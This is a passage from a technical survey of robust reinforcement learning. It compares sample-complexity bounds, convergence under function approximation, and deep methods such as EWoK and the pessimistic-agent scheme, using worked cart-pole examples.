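When γ = 0.9, the range is at most 3.6 with σ = 0.2, but it can reach 10 in an ordinary problem. When γ = 0.99, these limits are 4.8 and 100. A narrower range means less variance in each draw, so fewer draws give the same accuracy.

Chen and colleagues find that the robust problem needs as many samples as the ordinary one if σ is below about 1 − γ. Above that, it needs fewer by a factor of σ/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the worked case and 20 when γ = 0.99. But part of this saving arises because an opponent who can send the system to the worst state from anywhere makes all states' prospects more alike, which leaves less to learn, much as contamination shortens the horizon.

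A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this scaling for every problem. Shi and colleagues construct two robust problems that require different policies but are so similar that no algorithm can reliably distinguish them from a small sample. With too few samples, any algorithm has at least a one-in-eight chance of missing the optimum by more than ε on one of them. The number of samples needed scales as SA·H²·min(H, 1/σ)/ε². This matches the upper bound, so robust value iteration is optimal up to constants and logarithms, though easier problems may need much less data.

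The bounds match only in how they scale. For γ = 0.9, the lower-bound theorem covers ε only up to about 0.005, so it does not formally apply to the worked example. At ε = 0.005, the formula without constants gives about 20 million samples per state-action pair, but the theorem with its constants rules out success only with fewer than about 210 samples per pair.

### What the extra factor of H means

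Jiao and Li's bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H, which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. The same gap exists in ordinary learning, where Li and colleagues proved in 2021 that the number of samples plain Q-learning needs grows as H⁴ on some problems. Jiao and Li conjecture, but have not proved, that their robust version has the same limitation, so a better proof might still reduce their bound.

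The smaller memory does not fully explain the gap. Wang, Bastian and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Wainwright in which a modified form of ordinary Q-learning reaches H³ through variance reduction. The program uses a large batch to compute an accurate update for one reference table, then uses small batches to estimate only how the update changes as the table moves away from that reference. The change is small, so its estimate has little noise. In the KL setting, Wang, Si, Blanchet and Zhou used this technique in a 2023 method to reduce H⁵ to H⁴. Wang, Zou and Wang expect it to improve their bounds too. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether model-free methods can be optimal in every regime while keeping their memory advantage.

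### Paying for memory with samples

That advantage grows with the number of states. The coarse cart-pole's 200 million transition probabilities take 1.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each, which fits in a laptop's memory. With 20 bins per variable instead of ten, there are 160,000 states, and the full model takes about 410 gigabytes. The Q-table at that size takes 2.6 megabytes, and Jiao and Li's program needs only several more arrays as large as the Q-table.

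The comparison somewhat overstates the storage a model needs. A model takes S²A storage when every state can follow every other, but a physics simulator usually moves the pole to one of a few neighbouring bins, and a program needs to store only the next states it has observed.

A stored model also has a practical benefit that the bounds do not reflect. Chen and colleagues point out that a program can reuse it for new tasks without collecting more data. Changing the radius is such a task, since the nominal model stays the same. An engineer can compare ten radii by running robust value iteration ten times on one dataset, whereas a model-free learner that discards its samples has to start again for each radius. Model-free learning makes most sense when samples are easy to generate and the model is too big to store even in compressed form.

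### The cost of a single trajectory

If a run visits all 1,000 pairs of the worked case equally often, the main term in Jiao and Li's single-trajectory bound is 20 million samples, the same as with generative access. If only one step in 100,000 visits the rarest pair, the term rises to 2 billion. The theorem guarantees accuracy for every entry in the table, so the number of samples needed depends on how often the run visits the rarest pair.

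The mixing term, tH/μ, accounts for the samples the run needs before its starting state stops mattering. With a mixing time of 1,000 steps, it adds 10 million samples under equal visits, or 1 billion with the neglected pair. The main term grows as ε shrinks and the mixing term does not, so mixing makes up a smaller share of the total when more accuracy is required.

A finite-time guarantee can be too loose to be informative. For example, with equal visits and the same mixing time, Yang and colleagues' chi-square bound comes to about 10⁴⁶ samples, mainly because it includes the ninth power of 1/μ, which alone contributes a factor of 10²⁷. The method itself may work well with ordinary amounts of data.

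### Why rare outcomes make chi-square and KL harder

Suppose an action keeps the pole steady (value 10) 99.9 per cent of the time and lets it fall (value 0) otherwise. There is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 draws include no fall, in which case the estimated model gives falling a probability of zero. The effect of this error on the worst-case value at radius 0.2 depends heavily on the uncertainty set.

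| Set | Correct value | Estimate without a fall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.99 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Total variation | 7.99 | 8 | 0.01 |
| Chi-square | 9.85 | 10 | 0.15 |
| KL | 9.37 | 10 | 0.63 |

A total variation opponent can add 0.2 to the probability of a fall whether or not the data contain one, so the estimation error stays small. The chi-square opponent multiplies that probability by 15 and the KL opponent by 63, but neither can raise it from zero. Wang, Bastian and colleagues show that the KL multiplier can be as large as 1/p, so an error in the estimated probability of a rare outcome can grow by a similar factor.

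Chen and colleagues conclude that learning under chi-square uncertainty is never easier than ordinary learning. Their lower bound, SA·H³(1 + Hρ)/ε², is at least as large as the ordinary one at every radius. In the worked case with ρ = 0.2, the upper bound scales to about 22 million samples and the lower bound to 12 million, compared with 4 million for ordinary learning. The upper and lower bounds agree for radii below (1 − γ)² or above 1, and differ by at most a factor of √H in between.

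#### The KL bounds of November 2026

For KL balls, Panaganti and Kalathil's 2022 bound contained a factor of e^H, which is about 22,000 when γ = 0.9 and about 10⁴³ when γ = 0.99. Later proofs replaced the exponential with powers of 1/p. But even the 2025 bound, SA·H⁴/(pε²), stays the same as the radius goes to zero. It should fall to the ordinary SA·H³/ε², because a ball of radius zero contains only the simulator.

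The bound of Wang, Bastian and colleagues does fall to that level when the radius is below both p and (1 − γ)². At larger radii, it still improves on earlier results. The next table applies the formulas to the worked case with a KL radius of 0.2.

| Bound | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, model-free | 40 billion | 400 trillion |
| 2025, model-based | 400 million | 40 billion |
| 2026, model-based | 40 million | 1.8 billion |

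(The first row uses the factor 1/p² from the 2024 paper. The 2026 paper lists the same result with 1/p.)

The 2026 paper proves that, at a moderate fixed radius, every algorithm needs more data as p, the probability of the rarest outcome, gets smaller. For radii between 1 − γ and log(1/p), its lower bound includes the term ρ²·SA·H²/(pε²). The paper's tables still show gaps between the upper and lower bounds in several regimes, although its conclusion says the results close the gap. At radius 0.2 with γ = 0.9, the upper bound is about 4 times the lower one when p = 0.1 and about 110 times when p = 0.001. The paper presents the result for model-based learning and says the analysis should carry over to model-free methods. The result has not yet been checked in simulations.

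Once the radius reaches log(1/p), only the worst possible next state matters, and the bound drops to SA/p and no longer contains ε. The learner then needs to know which next states are possible but not how likely they are, so more draws don't help after every possible state has appeared once. An outcome with probability 0.1 is missing from 35 per cent of batches of ten draws but from only 1 per cent of batches of 44.

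With p = 0.1, the upper bound for the worked case drops abruptly, from about 440 million samples just below the threshold to 10,000 at the threshold. The bound is higher below the threshold because the worst-case average there still depends on the exact probabilities. The large-radius problem therefore takes few samples to learn, but the resulting policy is chosen as if a one-in-ten fall and a one-in-a-million fall were equally certain.

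### Average reward instead of discounted reward

For a machine that runs indefinitely, an engineer may care about the undiscounted average reward per step. Bounds then depend not on the effective horizon but on the mixing time or the bias span, which measures how much the starting state can affect total reward relative to the long-run average. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) proves model-free bounds that scale as 1/ε² for contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets. For KL and chi-square sets, *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Roch, Atia and Wang, 2026) obtains a bound of SA times the squared span, divided by ε to a power slightly above 2. Both papers assume that every policy can eventually reach every state from every other, under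 every model in the set. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) relaxes this to weak communication, under which some policy connects the states that matter in the long run. Its policy-learning bound is SA times the squared span, divided by p²ε², for KL, total variation and Wasserstein sets.

### Why training on K simulators has no comparable bound

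If values were stored in a table and the K simulators were deterministic, one draw from each simulator per state-action pair would be enough to compute the robust update exactly. Three simulators and 1,000 pairs would need 3,000 draws, whatever the value of ε.

Such a count does not apply to robust MPO, which trains a neural network on continuous states. S is infinite, and the program may never visit exactly the same state twice, so the network has to infer values for new states from those it has seen. The number of samples it needs therefore depends on how well it generalises, which states the policy reaches during training and whether the optimiser finds a good fit. Mankowitz and colleagues' error bound takes the network's largest error as given and does not relate it to the number of samples. Chen and colleagues restrict most of their theory to tables and note that sharp results exist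 only in relatively basic settings. Bounds for simpler function classes, such as linear ones, need further assumptions. The published numbers of training episodes for robust MPO come from particular experiments and do not predict how many another task would need.

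## Convergence when values are approximated

The simplest alternative to a table is a linear function. The designer chooses d features of the state, such as the pole's tilt and the square of its speed, and the program represents the value as a weighted sum of them, V(s) = w₁ψ₁(s) + … + w_dψ_d(s). With 50 features, it learns 50 weights instead of the coarse cart-pole's 10,000 state values. The robust Bellman update of such a function is usually not a weighted sum of the same features, so the program has to replace it with the closest weighted sum, normally by least squares over the states it has visited. This replacement, called a projection, can cancel the shrinkage that the tabular proof depends on.

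### How the fit can undo the update

In one example, two states have one action each and no reward, so every robust value is 0. From either state, the simulator moves to the second state with probability 0.01 and to the first otherwise. The program approximates the values with a single weight w, as w in the first state and 2w in the second. This approximation represents the correct values exactly when w = 0.

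Suppose w starts at −1, which gives values of −1 and −2. A total variation opponent with σ = 0.2 raises the probability of the second state to 0.21, so the lowest average value is −1.21. With γ = 0.9, the exact robust update gives −1.089 in both states, and the largest error falls from 2 to 1.089. But no nonzero w can give both states the same value, and 99 per cent of the data come from the first state, so the least-squares fit sets w to about −1.068. The second state's value is then −2.136, further from 0 than at the start. Each round multiplies w by 1.068, so w is about −710 after 100 rounds. Without the opponent, each round multiplies w by 0.891 and the values converge.

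Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, trace the problem to two different measures of distance. The exact robust operator shrinks the largest error over all states, while least squares controls the average squared error over visited states. In ordinary, non-robust evaluation of a fixed policy, both steps behave well under the average squared error, because the update averages over the same transitions that determine how often the run visits each state. The robust update instead averages under a worst-case model, which can put a lot of weight on states that the nominal run rarely visits and that therefore count for little in the fit.

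### A limit on how much likelier a transition can become

Tamar, Mannor and Xu gave a sufficient condition for convergence in 2014. There must be a number β below 1 such that

γ p(s′ | s, a) ≤ β p°(s′ | s, a)

for every transition and every model p in the uncertainty set, where p° is the nominal model. No model in the set may therefore make any transition more than β/γ times as likely as it is in the simulator.

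The proof adapts the tabular argument. The lowest averages of two value functions V and V′ differ by no more than the average of |V − V′| under one of the worst-case models. By the condition, γ times that average is at most β times the average under the nominal model. Neither averaging over nominal transitions nor projection can increase the root-mean-square difference between V and V′ across the states that the nominal run visits. The combined step therefore multiplies this difference by at most β, and repeated updates converge to a single function. Its root-mean-square error is at most 1/(1 − β) times that of the best fit the features allow.

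This allows little robustness, because the factor β/γ must be below 1.11 when γ = 0.9 and below 1.0101 when γ = 0.99. A total variation opponent with σ = 0.2 makes a fall three times as likely in the running example, and the factor is 21 in the two-state example, both above these limits.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that no radius is small enough to satisfy the condition for every simulator. Their counterexample covers all f-divergences, including total variation, KL and chi-square. In the simulator, one action leads to a particular state with a small probability α. An opponent who raises this probability to α/γ violates the condition, yet the divergence between the two distributions goes to zero as α does. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.001, the opponent adds only about 0.0001 to the probability,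 which a chi-square radius of 0.00002 allows.

A small enough radius can still satisfy the condition for a particular simulator. In the running example with γ = 0.9, a chi-square radius below about 0.0014 is small enough, and the rarest outcome sets this limit. The counterexample does not show that learning diverges whenever the condition fails, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

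### Two uncertainty sets built for function approximation

Zhou and colleagues designed two uncertainty sets that allow unbiased estimates of robust targets from nominal samples, without finding a threshold or temperature for each state and action.

For the double-sampling set, the program draws m next states from the same state and action. These start with equal weights, and the opponent can change the weights within a radius δ. With m = 2, the target is

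r(s, a) + γ [½(V(s₁′) + V(s₂′)) − δ |V(s₁′) − V(s₂′)|],

so the better draw has weight ½ − δ and the worse one ½ + δ. In the running example, the values of two independent draws differ by 3.08 on average, so δ = 0.2 lowers the mean from 7.4 to about 6.78.

For the standard sets, a worst case computed from a small batch is too high on average. Here the same kind of calculation is unbiased because it defines the set. Every model in the set comes from drawing a batch of next states and then picking one with altered weights. However, this set offers limited protection. Even at the largest radius, δ = ½, where the opponent always picks the worse of the two draws, the average falls only to 5.86, and no outcome becomes more than twice as likely. If the simulator is deterministic, the two draws are identical and the target is the ordinary one.

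Double sampling increases the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of 1 + 2δ, so it satisfies the condition of Tamar and colleagues when the radius δ is below (1 − γ)/(2γ). This limit is only about 0.056 when γ = 0.9 and 0.005 when γ = 0.99. In the running example, these radii lower the average from 7.40 to 7.23 and 7.38, respectively.

The second is an integral-probability-metric (IPM) set, which limits how much the average of any function in a chosen class may change. For the class, Zhou and colleagues use weighted sums of the features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. The first feature is the constant 1, whose average is the same under every distribution. Switching from the nominal distribution to another shifts the averages of the remaining features by some vector y, and the radius limits the length of y to δ. The average value changes by the inner product of y and the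 weights, which is lowest when y points directly against the weights. Hence

lowest average = E[V] − δ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, leaving out the constant's weight. If V = 10 − 3 × tilt − 4 × speed, then ‖w‖ = 5, and a radius of 0.1 lowers the average by 0.5. One next state is enough for an unbiased target, even in a deterministic simulator. The formula does allow negative probabilities, which can make it too pessimistic when many transitions have probability zero.

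A more serious problem is that the penalty, like the constant in the contamination update, is the same for every state and action. Subtracting it from every target changes only the weight on the constant feature, so the other weights are the same as in ordinary policy evaluation and the ranking of actions does not change. With linear functions and exact updates, the method should therefore learn the ordinary policy and assign it lower values, provided that the features used to improve the policy can also represent a constant.

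### The robust natural actor-critic

Zhou and colleagues use these sets in an algorithm called the robust natural actor-critic (RNAC). Each of its T rounds has three steps:

1. The current policy runs in the nominal simulator for K steps. At each step, the program computes the robust target and moves the critic's weights towards it: w ← w + αψ(s)[target − V(s)], where α is a step size. With double sampling, the run continues from one of the two draws, chosen at random.
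2. With the critic fixed, the policy runs for another N steps. The program fits a second linear function, with weights u, to the robust targets, which gives an estimate of each action's robust Q-value.
3. The program adds ηu to the actor's weights, where η is another step size. This multiplies the probability of each action by e^(η × estimated Q) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

If η = 0.5 and one action's estimated Q-value is 2 higher than another's, the third step multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

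The final policy's shortfall from the robust optimum has three parts. The optimisation error comes from stopping after T rounds. The statistical error comes from limited data and shrinks as 1/√K + 1/√N. The approximation error comes from values and policies that the features cannot represent, so more rounds or data do not reduce it.

If the step size η grows geometrically from round to round, the optimisation error shrinks geometrically, so about 1/ε² samples suffice for accuracy ε, apart from the approximation error. With a constant step size, the average shortfall over all T policies shrinks as 1/T, so the method needs about 1/ε rounds of 1/ε² samples each, or 1/ε³ in total. Zhou and colleagues also prove a bound of 1/ε⁴ samples for more general functions, using double sampling and a constant step size.

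The 1/ε² result is hard to use. When γ = 0.99, the theorem requires the step size η to grow at least a hundredfold in every round, while its bound on the optimisation error shrinks by at most 1 per cent per round. Zhou and colleagues say that constant steps are preferable in practice. The theorem also multiplies the statistical and approximation errors by more than 20,000. Like the bound for robust MPO, its bound is therefore uninformative unless those errors are below about 0.005.

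The theorems assume that, under every policy, the influence of the starting state decays geometrically. They also assume that if a function fits well on the states reached in the nominal run, it fits reasonably well on those reached under the worst-case models. For the IPM set, the constant-step theorem also assumes the condition of Tamar and colleagues.

### Tests on simulated robots and a TurtleBot

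In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues used neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. They combined the robust targets with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They trained policies on three MuJoCo robots for 3 million steps each and averaged the results over 30 seeded runs. In the main tests, they raised the stiffness of a hopper's leg joint from 0 to as much as 50 and of a walker's foot joint from 0 to as much as 40. They also cut the range of a half-cheetah's back actuator from 1.0 to as little as 0.3.

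With double sampling, the robust policies earned slightly less than PPO in the unaltered simulator but lost reward much more slowly as changes to the simulator grew. With the IPM penalty, they matched or beat PPO in the unaltered simulator, and their rewards again fell more slowly. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards randomness in the policy, did about as well as RNAC on the hopper when gravity changed but worse when the leg joint stiffened. On the half-cheetah, the robust policy improved on PPO, but PPO was a weak baseline there. The PPO-based methods earned under 3,000, while soft actor-critic earned over 14,000.

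The theory does not explain these gains. The double-sampling runs used γ = 0.99 and δ = 1/6, and this δ is 33 times the limit sufficient for convergence. Because MuJoCo is deterministic, Zhou and colleagues added actuator noise between −0.005 and 0.005. The opponent could only reweight the next states that this small noise produced, which are unlikely to include those of a robot with a much stiffer joint.

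The IPM runs used δ = 10⁻⁵. Even if the network's weight vector had length 100, the penalty would be only about 0.001 per step and the same for every action. Zhou and colleagues attribute the good performance in the unaltered simulator to regularisation of the network's parameters. Regularisation might also explain some of the robustness, but the experiments do not test this.

They also trained policies for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. It drove forward at 15 centimetres per second while the policy controlled how fast it turned, with commands ranging from −2 to 2. The task was to reach a target within two metres. They trained the double-sampling policy with random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 added to the command, and the IPM policy without noise. In the tests, the noise was between 1.0 and 1.5, so it always shifted the turning command in the same direction.

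The double-sampling policy reached the target in every test run. A policy trained with another form of action noise succeeded in 67.5 per cent of runs, one trained with randomised dynamics in 9 per cent, and PPO in none. In the corresponding IPM test, the success rates were 100, 13, 2 and 0 per cent. The double-sampling guarantee would not cover the test noise at any radius, because that noise never occurs in training. The paper plots paths from the simulator and shows the physical robot in a video.

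### Learning without a projected contraction

Wang and Zou's 2021 work on contamination also included robust TDC (temporal difference learning with gradient correction), a method for linear functions. It estimates the robust value of a fixed policy from a single trajectory, but doesn't improve the policy. It uses gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between V and its projected robust update, rather than repeating the projected update, so it doesn't need a contraction. This squared distance may not be convex, however, so the weights are proven to converge only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and this may be a poor local minimum.

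*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) also uses linear functions, but bounds the distance to the optimal robust Q-function itself. The theorem holds for chi-square sets of any radius and for any discount factor below 1, with data from a single trajectory.

Liang and colleagues used running averages to handle the square root in the chi-square dual, whereas this method removes it. For any positive z, √z is the lowest value of z/(2u) + u/2 over positive u. Substituting this gives

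lowest average = max over η and u > 0 of { η − ½√(1 + ρ) × (E[(η − V)₊²]/u + u) },

where η is the dual's unknown number again. A single next state now gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed η and u. In the running example with ρ = 0.2, the best values are about 14.34 for η and 7.60 for u, and the formula gives 6.01, as before. Mandal and colleagues represent η and u as functions of features too, so the program does not have to store them for every state and action. They keep u above a small floor ℓ because the gradients contain 1/u². The floor lowers the worst-case value by at most ½ℓ√(1 + ρ).

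The method also freezes the value function during each block of the trajectory. It uses N transitions to fit η and u for the frozen values, then another K transitions to fit a new Q-function to the resulting targets. The proof compares each fitted Q-function with the exact robust update, which is a contraction. Projection adds an error in each block, but each later block multiplies that error by γ. The total error is therefore at most the largest error from a single block divided by 1 − γ.

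The single-block error must be small in every state and for every function that might arise during learning. Features that can represent the correct Q-function do not guarantee this, as the two-state example shows. A chi-square radius of about 4 lets the opponent raise the second state's probability to 0.21. The fit can then differ from the exact update by 4.9, which adds 49 to the error bound, even though the program clips all values to between −10 and 10. The theorem removes the limit on the radius but depends on features that fit the robust updates closely.

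If the features are good enough for accuracy ε, about 1/ε⁶ samples suffice. Most of these are used to fit η and u. Higher accuracy requires a lower floor, which makes the gradients larger.

Mandal and colleagues also tested a neural version on a simulated pendulum whose motor reversed each nonzero command with probability 0.1 in training. Their chi-square radius of 0.25 covers reversal probabilities up to 0.25, so this test, unlike the TurtleBot one, included changes inside the uncertainty set. At a reversal probability of 0.25, two robust versions outscored ordinary deep Q-learning by 129 points (95 per cent interval 95 to 164) and 125 points (86 to 165), averaged over ten seeds. The differences were small when reversals were rarer than in training.

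### Learning online with general functions

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, consider a learner that acts in episodes of fixed length and has to explore for itself, without resetting the system to chosen states. Its regret is the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy it used, summed over all episodes.

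The algorithm keeps every function whose robust Bellman error on the data so far is small enough. From these, it picks the one that predicts the highest return and follows the corresponding policy for one episode. If the prediction was too optimistic, the new data can rule that function out.

The bound on regret over K episodes grows in proportion to √K, so running a hundred times as many episodes reduces the bound on the average shortfall by a factor of ten. The policies' average robust value approaches the optimum, up to an error from approximating the dual variables. The regret bound does not depend directly on the number of states, but it grows with the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which roughly counts how often a new policy can reveal an error that did not show in earlier data.

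Ghosh and colleagues avoid the projection problem by assuming completeness, meaning that the robust update of any function in the class is also in the class. The two-state example violates this assumption because the update gives both states the same nonzero value. They also assume that the worst-case models use only transitions that are possible in the nominal model. Without this second assumption, online learning can take exponentially many samples.

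Their sample bounds scale as 1/ε², but the bound for KL looks wrong for small radii. It is proportional to the square of the radius and so goes to zero with it, while a lower bound that the paper lists for tabular problems grows as the radius shrinks, so the two bounds cannot both hold. The algorithm is also hard to run with neural networks because it has to search all the functions that fit the data. The neural version that Ghosh and colleagues tested on the cart-pole replaces this search with occasional random actions.

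### Continuous states with several models

Li and colleagues prove convergence for continuous states without limiting the discount factor or the size of the uncertainty set. Their set consists of mixtures of K given models, and the opponent can choose a different mixture in each state. To evaluate a policy, the program fixes the opponent's mixture and estimates the policy's values under it. This is an ordinary evaluation problem, for which linear projection is safe. The program then shifts the mixture towards the models with lower estimated returns and repeats.

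The estimates converge to the policy's robust value, up to the approximation error of the features, using about 1/ε² samples. If the set of actions is finite, an outer loop that improves the policy finds a near-optimal one at the same rate. But the program needs samples from all K models, so the result doesn't apply to learning from one simulator. It does provide a sample bound for training on several simulators, though for a different algorithm than robust MPO, which has no such bound.

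| Method | Data | What converges, and to what | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, double sampling | Two draws per step | Policy, to near the robust optimum | Very small radius |
| Zhou and colleagues, IPM | One draw per step | Policy, to near the robust optimum | Small radius, linear values |
| Wang and Zou, robust TDC | Single trajectory | Value weights, to a stationary point | Contamination set, fixed policy |
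| Mandal and colleagues | Single trajectory | Q-function, to near the optimal robust one | Features must fit every robust update |
| Ghosh and colleagues | The learner's own episodes | Average robust value of the policies, to near the optimum | Completeness |
| Li and colleagues | Samples from K models | Policy, to near the robust optimum | Needs all K models |

### The gap between these theorems and deep networks

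None of these theorems covers a deep network as engineers usually train it. The linear results assume fixed features, but a network's features change with every update. The results for general functions assume that training finds the best-fitting function in the class, but gradient descent on a network may stop at a worse one. Deep methods also often reuse stored data from many earlier policies, whereas the proof by Zhou and colleagues uses fresh data from the current policy, and the one by Mandal and colleagues uses data from one fixed policy. Mandal and colleagues say their analysis leaves out learned features, stored data and non-convex training.

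A low training loss does not guarantee convergence, because it only averages the error over the states that training visits. In the two-state example, the values diverge even though the first fit has a root-mean-square error of only about 0.11.

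## Deep learning algorithms that use one simulator

To train a cautious critic, a deep method needs worse next states than its simulator usually produces. Robust MPO gets them from altered simulators. With a single simulator, a method can draw several next states and keep a bad one, try a second action from the same state, or alter stored transitions. It can also train a generative model on a fixed dataset and draw next states from the model.

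### Drawing several next states and keeping a bad one

EWoK, the method of Wang, Gadot and colleagues, takes its name from "estimated worst kernel". It changes what the simulator returns and leaves the learning algorithm alone. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action a in the current state s.
2. The program draws N next states from the nominal simulator, all from the same s and a.
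3. It keeps one of them, choosing s′ with probability proportional to e^(−V(s′)/κ). V is the current value network, and κ is a temperature that the engineer sets.
4. It stores this transition, and the run continues from the chosen next state.
5. An ordinary algorithm, such as PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), trains on the stored transitions.

This is the exponential tilting that produces the worst case in a KL ball, applied to samples instead of probabilities. In the running example, exact tilting at a temperature of 5 lowers the average next-state value from 7.4 to 4.86. A finite batch lowers it less, to 6.59 with two draws and 5.33 with ten, because small batches often contain no fallen pole. The program can only choose outcomes that appear in the batch, so a batch of N draws makes no outcome more than N times as likely as it is in the simulator.

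EWoK has an advantage over methods that change only the critic's target. In the previous section's two-state example, the values diverged because the fit used data from the nominal model while the update used the worst-case model. EWoK's data and update both use the same estimated worst-case model, at least while that estimate stays fixed.

#### What the theorem covers

The convergence theorem applies to one fixed policy. Each round computes the policy's exact values under the current model, finds the exact worst model in the KL ball for those values, and evaluates the policy again under that model. After n rounds, the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error.

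In the proof, the old values have their lowest average under the new model, so switching to it cannot raise the policy's value in any state. The values therefore fall from round to round, but never below the robust values. Each round lowers them at least as far as one robust Bellman update would, and that update shrinks the error by a factor of γ.

In the actual program, the policy changes during training, a neural network computes the values, and the worst model comes from N draws. The program also uses the same temperature for every state and action, whereas a ball of fixed radius requires a different one for each. This simplification can eliminate the contraction property.

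In the running example with a temperature of 2, the tilted average is 1.24. Raising the values of the steady and wobbling poles by 1 lowers the average to 0.94, because the tilt now gives those outcomes less weight. If the fallen pole's value also drops by 1, the average becomes −0.32. No value has changed by more than 1, but the average has changed by 1.57, which is still 1.41 after multiplying by γ = 0.9. With a fixed radius, this cannot happen because the update is a contraction. Adding κ times the KL divergence to the target would also restore the contraction. The example shows that the usual proof no longer applies to EWoK, but not that EWoK diverges in practice.

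#### Tests on a grid, a cart-pole and walking robots

Wang, Gadot and colleagues first tested EWoK on a small grid where a robot walks near a cliff. The robot moves as commanded with probability 0.9, and a fall brings a 10-point penalty and sends it back to the start. Under the best policy for the nominal model, the robot walks right beside the cliff. With five draws per step, EWoK learned a policy that keeps the robot away from the cliff, much like the optimal robust policy, which the researchers computed separately.

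The cart-pole experiments trained EWoK with 15 draws per step, then tested it with changes to the cart's mass, the pole's mass, the pole's length or gravity. The pole's length was 0.5 in training and ranged from 0.25 to 5 in testing. Away from the training values, EWoK did better than both the ordinary algorithm and domain randomisation, which trains on randomly altered simulators. Domain randomisation had an advantage in this comparison, because it trained a separate policy for each parameter and varied that parameter during training. The experiments used 40 random seeds with deep Q-learning and 20 with PPO, but the paper reports the rewards only as plots.

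For the walking robots, the researchers used ten draws and a temperature of 0.2. At that temperature, a next state gets about 148 times the weight of one whose value is higher by 1. When the values in a batch differ by more than 1, the program nearly always keeps the worst of the ten. Using fewer draws reduced the benefit, but using more did not steadily increase it. Lower temperatures helped in the disturbed simulators, though the researchers warn that very low ones can make the policy too conservative.

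#### The cost of the extra draws

The walking experiments ran for a million steps with ten draws per step, for a total of 10 million simulated transitions. Robust MPO with three simulators would need 3 million for the same number of steps. With EWoK, the engineer doesn't have to build altered simulators, but training can take more simulator calls than training with them would. The simulator must also be able to return to the same state before each draw.

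In these experiments the extra calls add little time, because MuJoCo is fast and training the networks takes much longer. Training with SAC took about six hours instead of five. With a slow simulator, the increase in training time could approach tenfold. The cart-pole is an exception because its noise enters after the physics, so a program could compute the physics once and add 15 different noise values to the result. The walkers' noise enters through the action, so every draw needs its own simulation.

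The stored data cause a less visible problem. With SAC, the buffer holds a million transitions and training lasts a million steps, so the earliest transitions stay in the buffer until the end. Their next states are supposed to be bad outcomes, but a barely trained value network selected them, so they are close to arbitrary. The program could store all N next states and choose again at each update, but that would take more memory.

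### Trying a second, harmful action

Hwang and Hong need only two simulator calls per step. Their adjacent contamination set allows the opponent to redirect a share R of the probability, but only to states that some action can reach from the current one. In terms of rewards, the update is

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) E[V] + γR × [the lowest V among states reachable from s].

The last term is the same for every action in a given state, but it varies between states, unlike the original contamination penalty. This makes actions that lead to a square beside a cliff less attractive.

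The set also works with a deterministic simulator, where KL and chi-square balls contain only the simulator itself. The opponent can still choose among the next states that other actions lead to, so the set amounts to an opponent who takes control with probability R at each step and chooses the worst action. This reasonably describes a faulty motor or a push that resembles a motor command. The set does not cover next states that no action in the simulator leads to, which a longer pole may reach.

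#### The pessimistic agent

For problems small enough for a table, the program keeps a list of the next states it has seen from each state. Hwang and Hong prove a sample bound of the same order as Wang and Zou's for ordinary contamination, assuming that each list already includes the worst reachable state. Such lists don't work in a continuous state space, so the deep version trains a second policy, the pessimistic agent, to earn as little reward as possible. Each step runs as follows:

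1. The robust agent acts in state s, and the simulator returns s′.
2. The program puts the simulator back in s, the pessimistic agent acts, and the simulator returns x′.
3. The program stores both transitions, and the run continues from s′.
4. The robust agent's critic moves towards r + γ[(1 − R)V(s′) + R V(x′)].
5. The pessimistic agent trains on its own transition with the sign of the reward reversed.

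If V(s′) = 8, V(x′) = 3 and R = 0.2, the bracketed term in the fourth step equals 7. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 7.93, compared with 8.92 for the ordinary algorithm. The pessimistic agent starts every step from the robust agent's state because it would otherwise end episodes early and visit too few states. Hwang and Hong combine this scheme with deep Q-learning for discrete actions and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm, for continuous actions.

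They prove nothing about the deep versions. The pessimistic agent also solves a slightly different problem from the one in the update. It learns which action leads to the lowest return if it stays in control, while the update needs the next state with the lowest value for the robust agent. Suppose the robust agent's value is 9 in next state A and 5 in next state B, but the return with the pessimistic agent in control is 0 from A and 3 from B. The pessimistic agent goes to A, but the update needs B.

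#### Does the pessimistic agent matter?

On the cliff grid, the pessimistic agent's choice of worst states almost matched the table's. In the deep experiments, with random actions and altered physical parameters, the robust versions earned more reward than the standard algorithms in some cases, but the standard algorithms could do better when nothing had changed.

The most informative experiment replaced the pessimistic agent with an untrained one that chose a reachable state at random. The DDPG version performed about as well as before. Hwang and Hong take this as evidence that their uncertainty set is stable even when the pessimistic agent is poor. But the result also suggests that the benefit in these tests did not come from finding the worst case. Mixing in random reachable states trains the critic for occasional random actions, which closely resemble the disturbance in the MuJoCo tests.

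The second agent also takes time to train. Total runtime rose from 11,415 to 28,619 seconds on one walking robot, from 16,915 to 26,845 on the hopper and from 14,512 to 27,028 on the half-cheetah. The random version would avoid most of the added time because it has no second policy to train, but it would still need the second simulator call.

### Altering transitions after the simulator has run

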